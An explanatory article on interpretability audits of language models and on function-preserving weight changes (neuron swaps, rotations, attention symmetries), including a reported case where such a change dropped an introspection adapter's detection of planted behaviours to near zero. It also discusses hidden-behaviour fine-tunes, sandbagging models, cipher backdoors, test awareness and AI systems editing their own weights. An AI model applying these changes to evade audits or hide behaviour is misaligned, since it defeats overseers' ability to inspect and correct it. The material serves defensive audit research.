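# Interpretability audits and function-preserving changes to a neural network's weights

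## What an interpretability audit reads, and how different weights can give the same behaviour

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, are set during training. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on, until the last layer produces an output. The intermediate results are called activations. An interpretability audit draws conclusions about a model from its weights or activations as well as its outputs.

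People who run such audits on language models mostly look for things the outputs might not show, such as a lie or an unintended aim. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits Marks and colleagues with introducing the "alignment audit", a systematic investigation into whether a model that seems well behaved has hidden misaligned objectives.

Many settings of a network's weights give exactly the same outputs, and whoever holds the weights can switch between these settings without retraining. The internals an auditor reads can therefore change while the behaviour stays the same. How much this matters depends on what the auditor hoped to learn from the internals.

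### What the internals add to the outputs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as access to a model's full activations, weights and architecture. Outsiders rarely have this access, and often they can only send prompts and read replies, at the developer's discretion.

Whether auditors should push for more access depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much access each had to the target model. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access to internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditing network was reasonably large. This is roughly what one would expect, since a fairness gap is calculated from average outputs.

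Goyal and colleagues tested lie detectors on four large language models and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest reply (0.5 is guessing). Giving the detector the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A detector given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer reached 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 reached by a detector given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. But even with full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. The training lies came from system prompts that instructed the model to deceive, and the detectors may partly have learned traces of that instruction.

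In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report even less encouraging results for white-box tools, which use a model's internals. They planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models and set an AI agent to find it. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% without using the internals, by having a second model write many varied passages for the target to continue. White-box tools helped a little on the models that were easiest to audit (46.9% against 40.2%) but slightly reduced success on models trained harder not to confess.

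Auditors read a model's internals mainly because some of what it represents never appears in its written output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description. They used the method in the audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one safety test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The descriptions also contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and checked their case studies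 by other means.

Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need is growing because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without spelling out the reasoning.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A program stores this vector along numbered axes, called coordinates. The meaning of coordinate 5, for example, depends only on the matrices that write to it and read from it.

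Attention moves information between tokens. If the token vectors are the rows of a matrix X, one attention head computes queries Q = X·W_Q, keys K = X·W_K and values V = X·W_V. It scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head averages the values with those weights. The head then multiplies the average by the output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position.

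The second kind of block, the gated MLP, works on each token separately. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) gives its formula as [σ(X·W_gate) ⊙ (X·W_up)]·W_down, where σ is a smooth nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The entries of the bracket are the MLP's neurons. Because σ acts on each entry separately, one cannot mix these neurons freely and compensate by adjusting the surrounding weights, so their coordinates are much less arbitrary than those of the residual stream.

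Normalization rescales the residual vector before it enters a block. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction that a change of coordinates has to preserve. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) includes this restriction in its definitions.

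### The tools

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. It is usually linear, which means it compares a weighted sum of the activation coordinates with a threshold. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this gap between correlation and cause among the field's unsolved problems.

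Single neurons make poor units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network meant to address this problem. It rewrites an activation vector as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and the auditor reads those features. In AuditBench, features about AI governance and regulation helped the agent discover a planted bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. With a prompting tool, the agent discovered it in 15, so this result does not support relying on SAEs alone.

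A steering vector is a direction that an auditor adds to the activations to change what the model does. Sheshadri and colleagues built theirs from the difference in activations between contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest answers. Steering for honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have.

Attribution gives an input or internal unit a score for how much it contributed to an output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to a case where a rigged calculator returned 492 and Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. They used the scores to trace the answer to a value the model had computed before calling the calculator.

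A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour. Researchers commonly look for circuits by activation patching. They run the model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output shifts towards the first's.

A LoRA adapter lets a developer fine-tune a model by training relatively few parameters. The developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA adds a low-rank correction to W. Sheshadri and colleagues used such adapters to plant their hidden behaviours. An auditor can inspect the adapter itself, since it contains a compact record of what the fine-tuning changed.

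### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Listing the neurons in the other order does not change f, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Replacing 2·ReLU(3x) with 0.2·ReLU(30x) does not change f either. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so multiplying the input weight by ten and dividing the output weight by ten cancel out.

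| Version | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Hidden values at x = 2 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2·ReLU(3x) | −ReLU(x − 1) | 6 and 1 | 11 |
| Swapped | −ReLU(x − 1) | 2·ReLU(3x) | 1 and 6 | 11 |
| Swapped and rescaled | −ReLU(x − 1) | 0.2·ReLU(30x) | 1 and 60 | 11 |

The outputs agree at every other x as well. The weights and the hidden values do not.

Suppose an auditor studied the original and found that x is above 1 exactly when neuron 1 is above 3. In the last version, neuron 1 is above 3 only when x is above 4, so this rule gives the wrong answer at x = 2. The rule is a carried-over tool, which means that the auditor fitted it on one set of weights and applied it to another. A re-fitted tool, which is fitted on the weights under audit, works here because neuron 1 is now above 0 exactly when x is above 1.

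The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that swaps and rescalings both work for ReLU layers of any width. A layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and each neuron can take any positive scale. For this f, swaps and rescalings are also the only ways to change the weights of a network with two hidden neurons without changing its behaviour. The survey cites a proof by Petzka and colleagues that two-layer ReLU networks have no other symmetries unless two neurons switch on at the same place. Here, one switches on at 0 and the other at 1.

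A function-preserving reparameterization is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. Karasan therefore requires that any statistic an auditor interprets as a property of the model's function keep the same value after every such change the architecture permits. The rule about neuron 1 fails this requirement because it describes only one of the sets of weights that compute the same function.

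### Symmetries, added parts and rewritten computation

Swapping and rescaling are symmetries, which some papers call gauge transformations. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) defines a symmetry as a transformation φ of the parameters such that the networks with parameters θ and φ(θ) compute the same function for all θ. Whether a change is a symmetry therefore depends on the architecture, not on the particular weights. Transformers have several families of symmetries, in attention, the residual stream and the MLP neurons. A symmetry loses no information and has an exact inverse, so an auditor who can identify the change can undo it. The danger is mainly to carried-over tools, which still use the old coordinates.

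Adding neurons that cancel each other out causes a different problem. Suppose f gains two more neurons, 4·ReLU(x + 2) and −4·ReLU(x + 2). They sum to zero for every x, so the output never changes, and the rule about neuron 1 still works because neuron 1 has not moved. But at x = 2 the new pair contributes +16 and −16, while the original neurons contribute 12 and −1, so an attribution score based on size ranks the useless pair first. Removing one neuron at a time is also misleading, because removing the first of the pair drops the output from 11 to −5 and makes that neuron look important. Re-fitted tools can also be misled, since they are fitted to activations that include the pair's. Reordering or rescaling neurons cannot remove the pair, so the auditor has to detect the cancellation. Idle neurons are a milder version of this problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that a ReLU neuron with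 weight 0 and bias 0 and another with weight 0 and bias −1 both output zero for every input, yet no swap or rescaling turns one into the other.

In the third case somebody, or some training process, has rewritten the computation: the weights give nearly the same outputs by different internal steps, and no symmetry relates them to the original. Compare f with

g(x) = 5·ReLU(x + 10) − ReLU(1 − x) + 6·ReLU(−x) − 49

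For every x from −10 upwards, f and g give exactly the same output, but their internals hardly match. At x = 2, for instance, g gives 60 − 49 = 11, as f does. The neurons of f switch on above 0 and above 1, while g has neurons that switch on below those points, plus one that stays on through the whole range. A correct account of how f works would therefore be false for g, and there is no inverse transformation to apply. At x = −12, f gives 0 and g gives 10, a difference that testing inputs between −10 and 10 would not reveal.

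Real networks do compute things in unexpected ways. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) through a Fourier transform, where a person would simply carry, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) offers some reassurance by proving that, under standard assumptions, behaviourally equivalent models have final-layer representations that differ only by an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift). But that result covers only exact equivalence and the last layer, and Karasan cites work by Nielsen and colleagues showing that models with nearly identical output distributions need not have similar representations. So when the computation has been rewritten, an auditor can reach a wrong conclusion even with a well-made re-fitted tool, by combining its reading with an explanation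 that held for the earlier weights.

### Ordinary reasons for changing the weights

Developers routinely change a model's coordinates even when no adversary is involved, most often when they quantize the model. Quantization means storing weights or activations with fewer bits so that the model runs faster and uses less memory.

The toy network shows why coordinates matter there. Suppose we round the incoming weights to a symmetric four-bit grid, with seven evenly spaced levels on each side of zero and the outermost level set by the largest weight. In the original network the incoming weights are 3 and 1, so the step is 3/7 and the 1 becomes about 0.86. This shifts the output at x = 2 from 11 to roughly 11.3. In the rescaled version, which computes the same function before rounding, the weights are 30 and 1, so the step is over 4 and the 1 rounds to zero. The second term of f then disappears,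 and the output becomes 12.

Large language models have the same problem with outliers, a few coordinates whose very large values stretch the grid for the rest. A rotation (a change of coordinates that preserves lengths and angles) can spread an outlier over many coordinates. QuaRot, a compression method from 2024, inserts fixed rotations into the residual stream and folds them into the neighbouring weights. SpinQuant learns which rotations work best. Bento and Seabra learn theirs while the model trains. With weights at four bits, their method lowered the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B from 11.16 to 5.45 on a short test passage. At full precision the rotation made no difference to perplexity, which was 4.08 both with it and in a control that had the same extra training but no rotation.

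An auditor who receives such a checkpoint may find that every coordinate of the residual stream has changed and that every probe carried over from the earlier model fails. A developer who only wanted a smaller model would have produced the same checkpoint.

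## Establishing who controls the weights, and when

Whether an auditor needs to worry about a change of coordinates depends on who could have made one. A probe fitted on Monday is safe to use on Friday as long as nobody else could change the weights in between. If the weights were on somebody else's computer on Wednesday, the auditor is relying on that person not to have changed them. In security engineering, a trust boundary separates what the defender controls or trusts from what an adversary can alter.

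Papers on audit tools often don't say who controls the weights, and when. In 2026, two groups of researchers judged one such tool, the introspection adapter, very differently, largely because they had made different assumptions about this.

### What an introspection adapter does

In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues train fine-tuned models to describe what the fine-tuning taught them. They fine-tune many copies of a base model, usually Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with a LoRA adapter that implants one known behaviour. One copy downplays fire risks, and another introduces errors when a user asks it to fix spelling. They build 682 of these copies in eight categories, and use six categories to train the introspection adapter behind most of their results.

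They then train one more LoRA adapter, the introspection adapter A, on all the copies together. At each step they load some copies, add A and ask general questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. Training updates only A, to minimize the average of −log p(y | x) under the combined model M + Δ + A. Here M is the base model, Δ is the adapter that implants a behaviour, x is the question and y is a correct description of the behaviour. A has to work with every Δ in the collection, and they hope it will also work with a Δ that isn't in the collection.

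A second stage discourages invented answers. Shenoy and colleagues run the adapter on copies they kept out of the first stage, and a language model scores each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The better answer in each pair must score at least 7 and at least 2 points higher than the worse one.

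The finished adapter is a carried-over tool, because an auditor adds it to a new fine-tune of the same base model and asks similar questions.

### How well it detects hidden behaviour

On AuditBench, an investigating agent found the planted behaviour in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best rival white-box tool. The adapter's true lead may be smaller, because the best prompting tool did almost as well in AuditBench's original runs, though the two set-ups may not be comparable.

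Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain text. Reading the training data might not reveal this attack, because the data is either harmless or encrypted. A language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses per model, which included the right behaviour 57.8% of the time. The adapter's answers revealed that the models had stopped refusing, but never mentioned the cipher.

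Two other tests gave partial results. In the first, a model had learned 52 behaviours that exploit the biases of a reward model (a model that scores answers during training). The adapter drew out 16 of them, compared with 2 without it, but never the underlying aim of scoring well. The second test used two models that deliberately underperform, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some form of underperformance, against 15.8% for similar models without that behaviour. This second result is weak evidence because Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless Llama fine-tune as a control.

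Even without an adversary, false alarms are a serious problem and the adapter can miss real behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues report that it often describes behaviours from its training set that the model does not have, especially when they apply it to the base model. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested an introspection adapter on eight fine-tunes of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. They counted a hit when at least one of five answers to a question named the right behaviour. The hit rate was 1.00 for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies and 0.00 for one that switches to French altogether. For the second model, at least 99% of the answers described a behaviour it did not have. For the French-phrases behaviour, changing only the LoRA settings used in fine-tuning cut the hit rate from nearly 1 to nearly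 0.

The test models may also be easier to audit than real ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that simple tools can recover what a narrow fine-tune was about from the activations. Shenoy and colleagues tried to limit such shortcuts, for example by mixing ordinary conversations into some of their training sets.

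### The result that divided the two groups

Merrill and Medley found in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (May 2026) that the adapter's detection rate on seven published fine-tunes fell from 100% to between 0 and 20% after a change to the weights that preserved the models' outputs. This change altered the coordinates that the unchanged adapter relied on.

This was a small test of one tool, with 30 questions and two answers to each question per fine-tune. Most of the behaviours were odd but harmless, such as replying like a frantic sous-chef. Detection rates without the adapter ranged from 0 to 60%, so for at least one altered model the auditor would have learned more by leaving the adapter off. Merrill and Medley did not re-fit the adapter on the altered weights, and they leave training a more robust adapter to future work.

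They also conjecture that changes of this class can defeat every audit tool that relies on a model's internals. This looks too broad, because in the two-neuron network a rule fitted afresh on the altered weights worked well. A claim limited to tools fitted on the original weights and then reused on the altered ones would be easier to defend, but it would still need tests on more than one tool.

After finding the result, Merrill and Medley asked Shenoy about it. They report the answer in their June 2026 blog post, *Defeating Introspection Adapters (and Why Threat Models Matter)*, where Medley uses the name zekem. Shenoy's team had been thinking of a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads training data, and the company trains the model, then runs the adapter in case the data has taught the model something malicious. In that setting the customer never touches the weights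 and so cannot change their coordinates, which means the result does not apply.

Merrill and Medley imagined a clinic that gets a finished fine-tuned model for patient intake from an outside company. The clinic worries that the model will steer patients towards drugs the company sells, so it runs the adapter. The company had full control of the weights until it handed them over.

Each side is right about its own case. Shenoy's assumption covers harmful behaviour that enters through training data, including the encrypted data in the cipher test, but not a checkpoint that someone else has controlled. Merrill and Medley's assumption covers that checkpoint, but their result gives a fine-tuning service no reason to stop using the adapter. The adapter paper could have prevented the confusion by stating its assumption. The cipher test is consistent with the reply, but the paper's opening refers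 generally to "model developers or users" who fine-tune a model, which a reader could easily take to include the clinic's supplier.

### Four audit situations

**A provider fine-tunes a model on a customer's data.** Between fitting the tool and using it, only the provider can change the weights directly, and the customer can influence them only through the provider's training procedure. Microsoft runs such a service, where customers upload files of example conversations. Its models include Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the base model of the main introspection adapter.

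The provider also has the training data, which it can use in an audit. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent receives both the base model and the customer's data, and is tested on eight adversarial fine-tunes and five benign ones. Kutsyk and Zieliński use the data to fit a new adapter for each model. They find the direction in the activations that separates the model's training prompts from neutral prompts, then train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers questions about itself. Across their eight models, this raised the average hit rate from 0.39 to 0.66 and cut the share of answers that named a wrong behaviour from 59% to 29%. A provider that can train an adapter for every job therefore has less reason to depend on a carried-over one.

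Providers can withdraw such services. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Other services accept finished weights. Amazon Bedrock customers have been able to upload their own versions of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models since November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import now supports OpenAI GPT OSS models* (2025). A cloud company that audits those uploads is in the clinic's position, even if it also runs a service that accepts only data.

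When a firm receives finished weights from a stranger, the stranger can make any change to them before delivery, and so can anyone who handles the file on the way. If the firm fitted its interpretability tool on the public base model, all of these changes happen after the tool is fitted and before it is used.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) studies a firm that trusts its base model and receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier. The firm can also fine-tune the base model on its own data to see what a clean update looks like. The attacker in this study plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data, but a malicious supplier could also edit the weights directly. Success against data poisoning would not show that the method works against a supplier that also edits the weights.

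The form of delivery also affects how much the supplier can change the network's coordinates. A full set of weights can include changes of any rank, but a LoRA adapter, which the firm can add to its own copy of the base model, has little room for a change of coordinates. Swapping two neurons changes a weight matrix by a correction of rank one, so an adapter of rank 16 (its two thin matrices are 16 wide) has room for about sixteen separate swaps in a layer with thousands of neurons.

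The firm should get the base model from its original publisher, not from the supplier. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) looks for signs that somebody has removed a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but its comparison with a reference model fails if the reference is not the model it is claimed to be.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) have already suggested, in *WaXup*, that an introspection adapter could certify fine-tuned checkpoints in the open-source community, where the weights come from strangers. They enlarge the training collection by averaging the weights of pairs of fine-tunes, which raised the rate of correct self-descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. Their robustness tests varied the LoRA rank, the learning rate and the length of training, none of which changes the base model's coordinates. They also write that their approach "naturally enforces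 permutation invariance in weights", meaning that the order of the neurons should not matter. This is hard to reconcile with Merrill and Medley's result. The claim would hold if the auditor reordered the adapter along with the model, but an auditor who does not know the new order cannot do that.

**An outside auditor examines a developer's own model.** The developer controls the weights before, during and after the audit. If the auditor receives a copy and fits its tools on that copy, nobody else can change the copy between fitting and use. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the auditor has to trust that the weights stay the same between sessions. In both cases the developer can deploy different weights afterwards, so the auditor also needs some proof of which weights it examined. Reusing a tool from an audit of an earlier release raises the same problem as the clinic case, even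 if the developer is honest and has only compressed the model.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) specifies its auditor's access unusually clearly. In the main setting, the auditor can query a fine-tuned model and its base model and see their next-token probabilities, but has no access to weights, internal states or fine-tuning data. A second setting adds access to the weights and internal states of both models. An audit report would also need to record who was running the models and whether anyone could have replaced the models.

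Introspection adapters suit this situation poorly, because building one takes hundreds of fine-tunes of the developer's model. They are also better at finding behaviours that fine-tuning added than behaviours that were there from the start, which are often what an outside auditor is looking for. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours from AuditBench. When the behaviour was added after adapter training, 22% and 26% of answers described it, compared with 8% and 10% when it was in the base model from the start.

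**A developer audits itself.** No outsider needs to hold the weights, but many insiders may change them. Training continues after the audit team has fitted its probes, and another team may rotate the residual stream before quantizing the model. These changes are harmless if the audit team is told about them. The harder cases involve an adversary already inside the trust boundary, who may be a dishonest employee, an intruder, or an AI system with access to the weights. Boëlle and colleagues point out that language models can now read and edit network weights, and warn that models could modify themselves or their successors.

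More often, nobody will have intended harm. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 public fine-tunes, many of them made for purposes unrelated to safety, and compared each with its base model on 1,523 safety prompts. They trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer or riskier. Their best design processes the base model's output and the fine-tuning update separately. A developer who fine-tunes with LoRA has both. An auditor with only the merged weights would have to subtract the base model's weights to recover the update, which works only if the two models still use the same coordinates.

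### Three questions for an audit paper

Merrill and zekem ask that audit papers state when the adversary can act, what it can touch and what it knows. The papers should name the period between fitting and use in which the auditor is trusting others. The things the adversary can touch include the training data, the weights and any reference model that the auditor treats as honest. Merrill and zekem recommend the usual assumption in security, that the adversary knows the defence and can adapt to it. They cite work on image classifiers, where many defences withstood the attacks their designers had tried and then failed against attacks tailored to them.

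Research on those classifiers now has a standard way of specifying who controls the weights, and when. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), the adversary acts when the classifier is in use. It knows the architecture, the parameters and the defence, but it can change only the input, by a bounded amount. It cannot change the training data or the parameters.

In Shenoy's reply about introspection adapters, the customer acts before training and can change only the data, which answers the first two questions. Shenoy does not specify what the customer knows. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, and the cipher attack hides its purpose from anyone who reads the data, but neither was designed with an introspection adapter in mind. A customer who expects the provider to use one might choose different data, and the provider cannot tell from the published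 detection rates how the adapter would then perform.

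## Listing the weight changes that leave a transformer's output unchanged

An auditor who did not control the weights the whole time needs to know how someone else could have changed them without changing the model's behaviour. The architecture determines which symmetries are available, and nearly all of them rely on the same algebra. When a vector passes through one matrix and then another, anyone can multiply the first matrix by an invertible matrix S and the second by S⁻¹, and the two cancel. Usually the model also transforms the vector between the two matrices, for example by normalizing it. S and S⁻¹ then cancel only if applying S before that step gives the same result as applying it after.

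*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the parts of a transformer on this principle. If nothing lies between the matrices, S can be any invertible matrix. If RMSNorm lies between them, S must be a rotation or reflection, and if an elementwise nonlinearity such as GELU does, S must be a reordering.

### Value and output matrices

If P is the matrix of a head's attention weights, the head adds P·X·W_V·W_O to the residual stream. Nothing nonlinear happens between W_V and W_O, and averaging over tokens does not interfere with a change of coordinates inside each value vector. So for any invertible S,

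P·X·(W_V·S)·(S⁻¹·W_O) = P·X·W_V·W_O

A head with two dimensions is small enough to check by hand. Let W_V = [[1,0],[0,2]] and W_O = [[1,1],[0,1]], whose product is [[1,1],[0,2]]. For S, take the 90-degree rotation R = [[0,−1],[1,0]]. Its inverse is [[0,1],[−1,0]], which gives

W_V·R = [[0,−1],[2,0]] and R⁻¹·W_O = [[0,1],[−1,−1]]

Their product is [[1,1],[0,2]] again. If the head attends only to a token whose vector is (1, 1), the value vector is (1, 2) before the rotation and (2, −1) after it. In both cases the head adds (1, 3) to the residual stream.

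S cannot mix the values of two heads, because each head averages its values with its own attention weights. Many models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head. Bento and Seabra point out that the query heads in such a group must also share one rotation. The same is true of a general S, so there is one free matrix per key-value head.

Bento and Seabra use only rotations because rotations preserve the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay penalizes during training. A general S does not preserve that sum, so it can change any further training even though it leaves the finished model's outputs unchanged.

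If the values have a bias b_V, it becomes b_V·S. Attention weights sum to one, so the value bias adds the same vector to every token. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that only the sum of this vector and the output bias affects the model. Moving a constant from one bias to the other therefore also leaves the output unchanged.

Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that LoRA adapters can also be changed without affecting the model's output. The adapter's correction is the product B·A. Replacing B with B·G and A with G⁻¹·A gives the same product for any invertible matrix G, so two adapter files can look unrelated but contain the same fine-tuning.

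### Query and key matrices

Attention scores depend on the queries and keys through X·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Xᵀ. If nothing comes between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, replacing W_Q with W_Q·A and W_K with W_K·(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every score unchanged. A can be any invertible d×d matrix, where d is the head's dimension, so this freedom has d² dimensions. Position encodings added to the input do not reduce it, since they only shift X. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the sinusoidal encoding of the original transformer.

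Rotary position encoding, which most current language models use, restricts which changes to a head's query and key weights leave the output unchanged. The encoding divides the head's d coordinates into d/2 planes and rotates each plane at its own rate as the position increases. The score between a query at position m and a key at position n is then computed from W_Q·R(m−n)·W_Kᵀ, where R(m−n) is the net rotation.

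Suppose somebody replaces W_Q with W_Q·A and W_K with W_K·B. The scores stay the same only if A·R(t)·Bᵀ = R(t) for every offset t. At t = 0 the rotation is the identity, so Bᵀ has to be A⁻¹. Substituting this gives

A·R(t) = R(t)·A for every t

A has to commute with all the rotations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that if the planes turn at different speeds, A cannot mix them, and that within each plane it must have the form [[a,−b],[b,a]], which is a rotation combined with a rescaling. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), the corresponding weight change rotates queries and keys together in each plane, while it multiplies one by some factor and divides the other by it.

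That leaves two free numbers for each of d/2 planes, or d in total. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) gives the same reduction from d² to d. A head of dimension 128 therefore has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The count is higher if some planes rotate at the same speed, because A can then mix those planes with one another. If a model leaves some coordinates of each head unrotated, the rotation also doesn't restrict how A acts within those coordinates.

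Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom further, since all query heads that share a key head must use the same A. Morrow calculates this for Llama-2-70B, which has 64 query heads and 8 key heads of dimension 128. Without rotary encoding, sharing reduces the query-key freedom in each layer from 1,048,576 dimensions to 131,072, and adding rotary encoding reduces it to 1,024.

The simplest change that still leaves the output unchanged is to multiply a head's W_Q by a constant c and divide its W_K by c. Training does not produce a natural value of c. In the eight public checkpoints Kim examined, the paired matrices had unequal sizes, and equalizing them would take factors between 0.837 and 1.077.

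Biases transform along with their matrices. Without rotary encoding, the key bias has no effect, because it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. In Morrow's small training runs, the gradients of the key biases were numerically zero. With rotary encoding, the key bias does have an effect, because its contribution to each score depends on the key's position. Zhao and colleagues describe softmax's invariance to a constant shift as a symmetry of any layer that feeds into a softmax. In a language model, adding the same vector to every token's weights in the final matrix shifts all the logits (the scores the model turns into token probabilities) equally, so the probabilities don't change.

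Some newer models, such as Qwen3, also apply RMSNorm to every query and key before the rotary step. The normalization cancels any positive rescaling of W_Q, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in its denominator, so W_K no longer has to compensate. RMSNorm's learned gains also limit which rotations of a plane leave the output unchanged. If the two gains in a plane are 1 and 2, turning the plane by 45 degrees before applying them gives a different result from turning it afterwards, and no other pair of gains makes up the difference. A quarter turn works because it swaps the two coordinates and flips one sign, so swapping the gains compensates. Other rotations leave the output unchanged only in planes where the two query gains are equal in size and so are the two key gains. Each plane can still be rescaled, but now through the gains, by multiplying both query gains by a number and dividing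 both key gains by it.

### The order of the heads, and a theorem about attention

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order does not affect the sum. With grouped-query attention, one can reorder the groups and the query heads within each group. Llama-2-70B has eight groups of eight query heads in each layer, so there are 40,320 possible orders for the groups and 40,320 for the heads within each group.

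For attention, the list may end here. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that the symmetry group of standard attention with h heads is exactly

((GL(d_k))^h × (GL(d_v))^h) ⋊ S_h

GL(d_k) is the group of invertible d_k×d_k matrices, and each head has one such matrix for its queries and keys. Each head also has a matrix from GL(d_v) for its values and outputs. S_h is the group of reorderings of the heads, and the symbol ⋊ means that reordering the heads also reorders their matrices. With rotary encoding, only the matrices in GL(d_k) that commute with the rotations still leave the output unchanged.

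The theorem requires the projection matrices to have full column rank, so no head has a redundant dimension. It also requires "head-wise attention controllability", which roughly means that suitable inputs can steer each head's attention separately. Wang and Wang show that, under these conditions, two equivalent layers must have the same attention weights, except that the heads may be in a different order, and that query-key changes and value-output changes are independent of each other.

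Tran and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotary attention. If two layers always give the same output, subtracting one from the other gives a single large layer whose heads sum to zero on every input. Tran and colleagues prove that heads with different scoring rules can sum to zero only if each head's product W_V·W_O is zero. Every head in the first layer must therefore have a partner in the second with the same scoring rule and the same value-output product. If the matrices have full rank, the two partners can differ only by the changes above.

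The theorems' conditions, which include different scoring rules for different heads, hold for almost every setting of the weights. That is enough for a model straight out of training, but someone who edits weights can choose the exceptions. For example, two heads with identical scoring rules always have the same attention weights, so their values can be mixed as freely as those of one head twice as wide. An auditor should check that the weights in the actual file meet the conditions before relying on either theorem.

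Neither theorem covers all the symmetries of a whole transformer. Wang and Wang extend theirs to complete models and describe the symmetry group as a product of separate groups, one per layer. That product leaves out changes of coordinates in the residual stream, which alter all the layers together. Tran and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has characterized all the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

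### MLP neurons

An ordinary MLP computes φ(X·W_1 + b_1)·W_2 + b_2, where the nonlinear function φ acts on each entry separately. Reordering the columns of W_1, the entries of b_1 and the rows of W_2 in the same way leaves the output unchanged. LLaMA-2 7B has 11,008 MLP neurons in each layer, and the number of ways to order them has almost 40,000 digits.

Mixing the neurons does not work, as an example with two ReLU neurons shows. ReLU turns the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0) and the inputs (0.5, −1.5) into (0.5, 0). Rewriting W_1 so that the neurons receive the sum and difference of the original inputs changes the two input pairs to (0, 2) and (−1, 2). ReLU turns both into (0, 2), so no choice of W_2 can recover the difference between the two cases.

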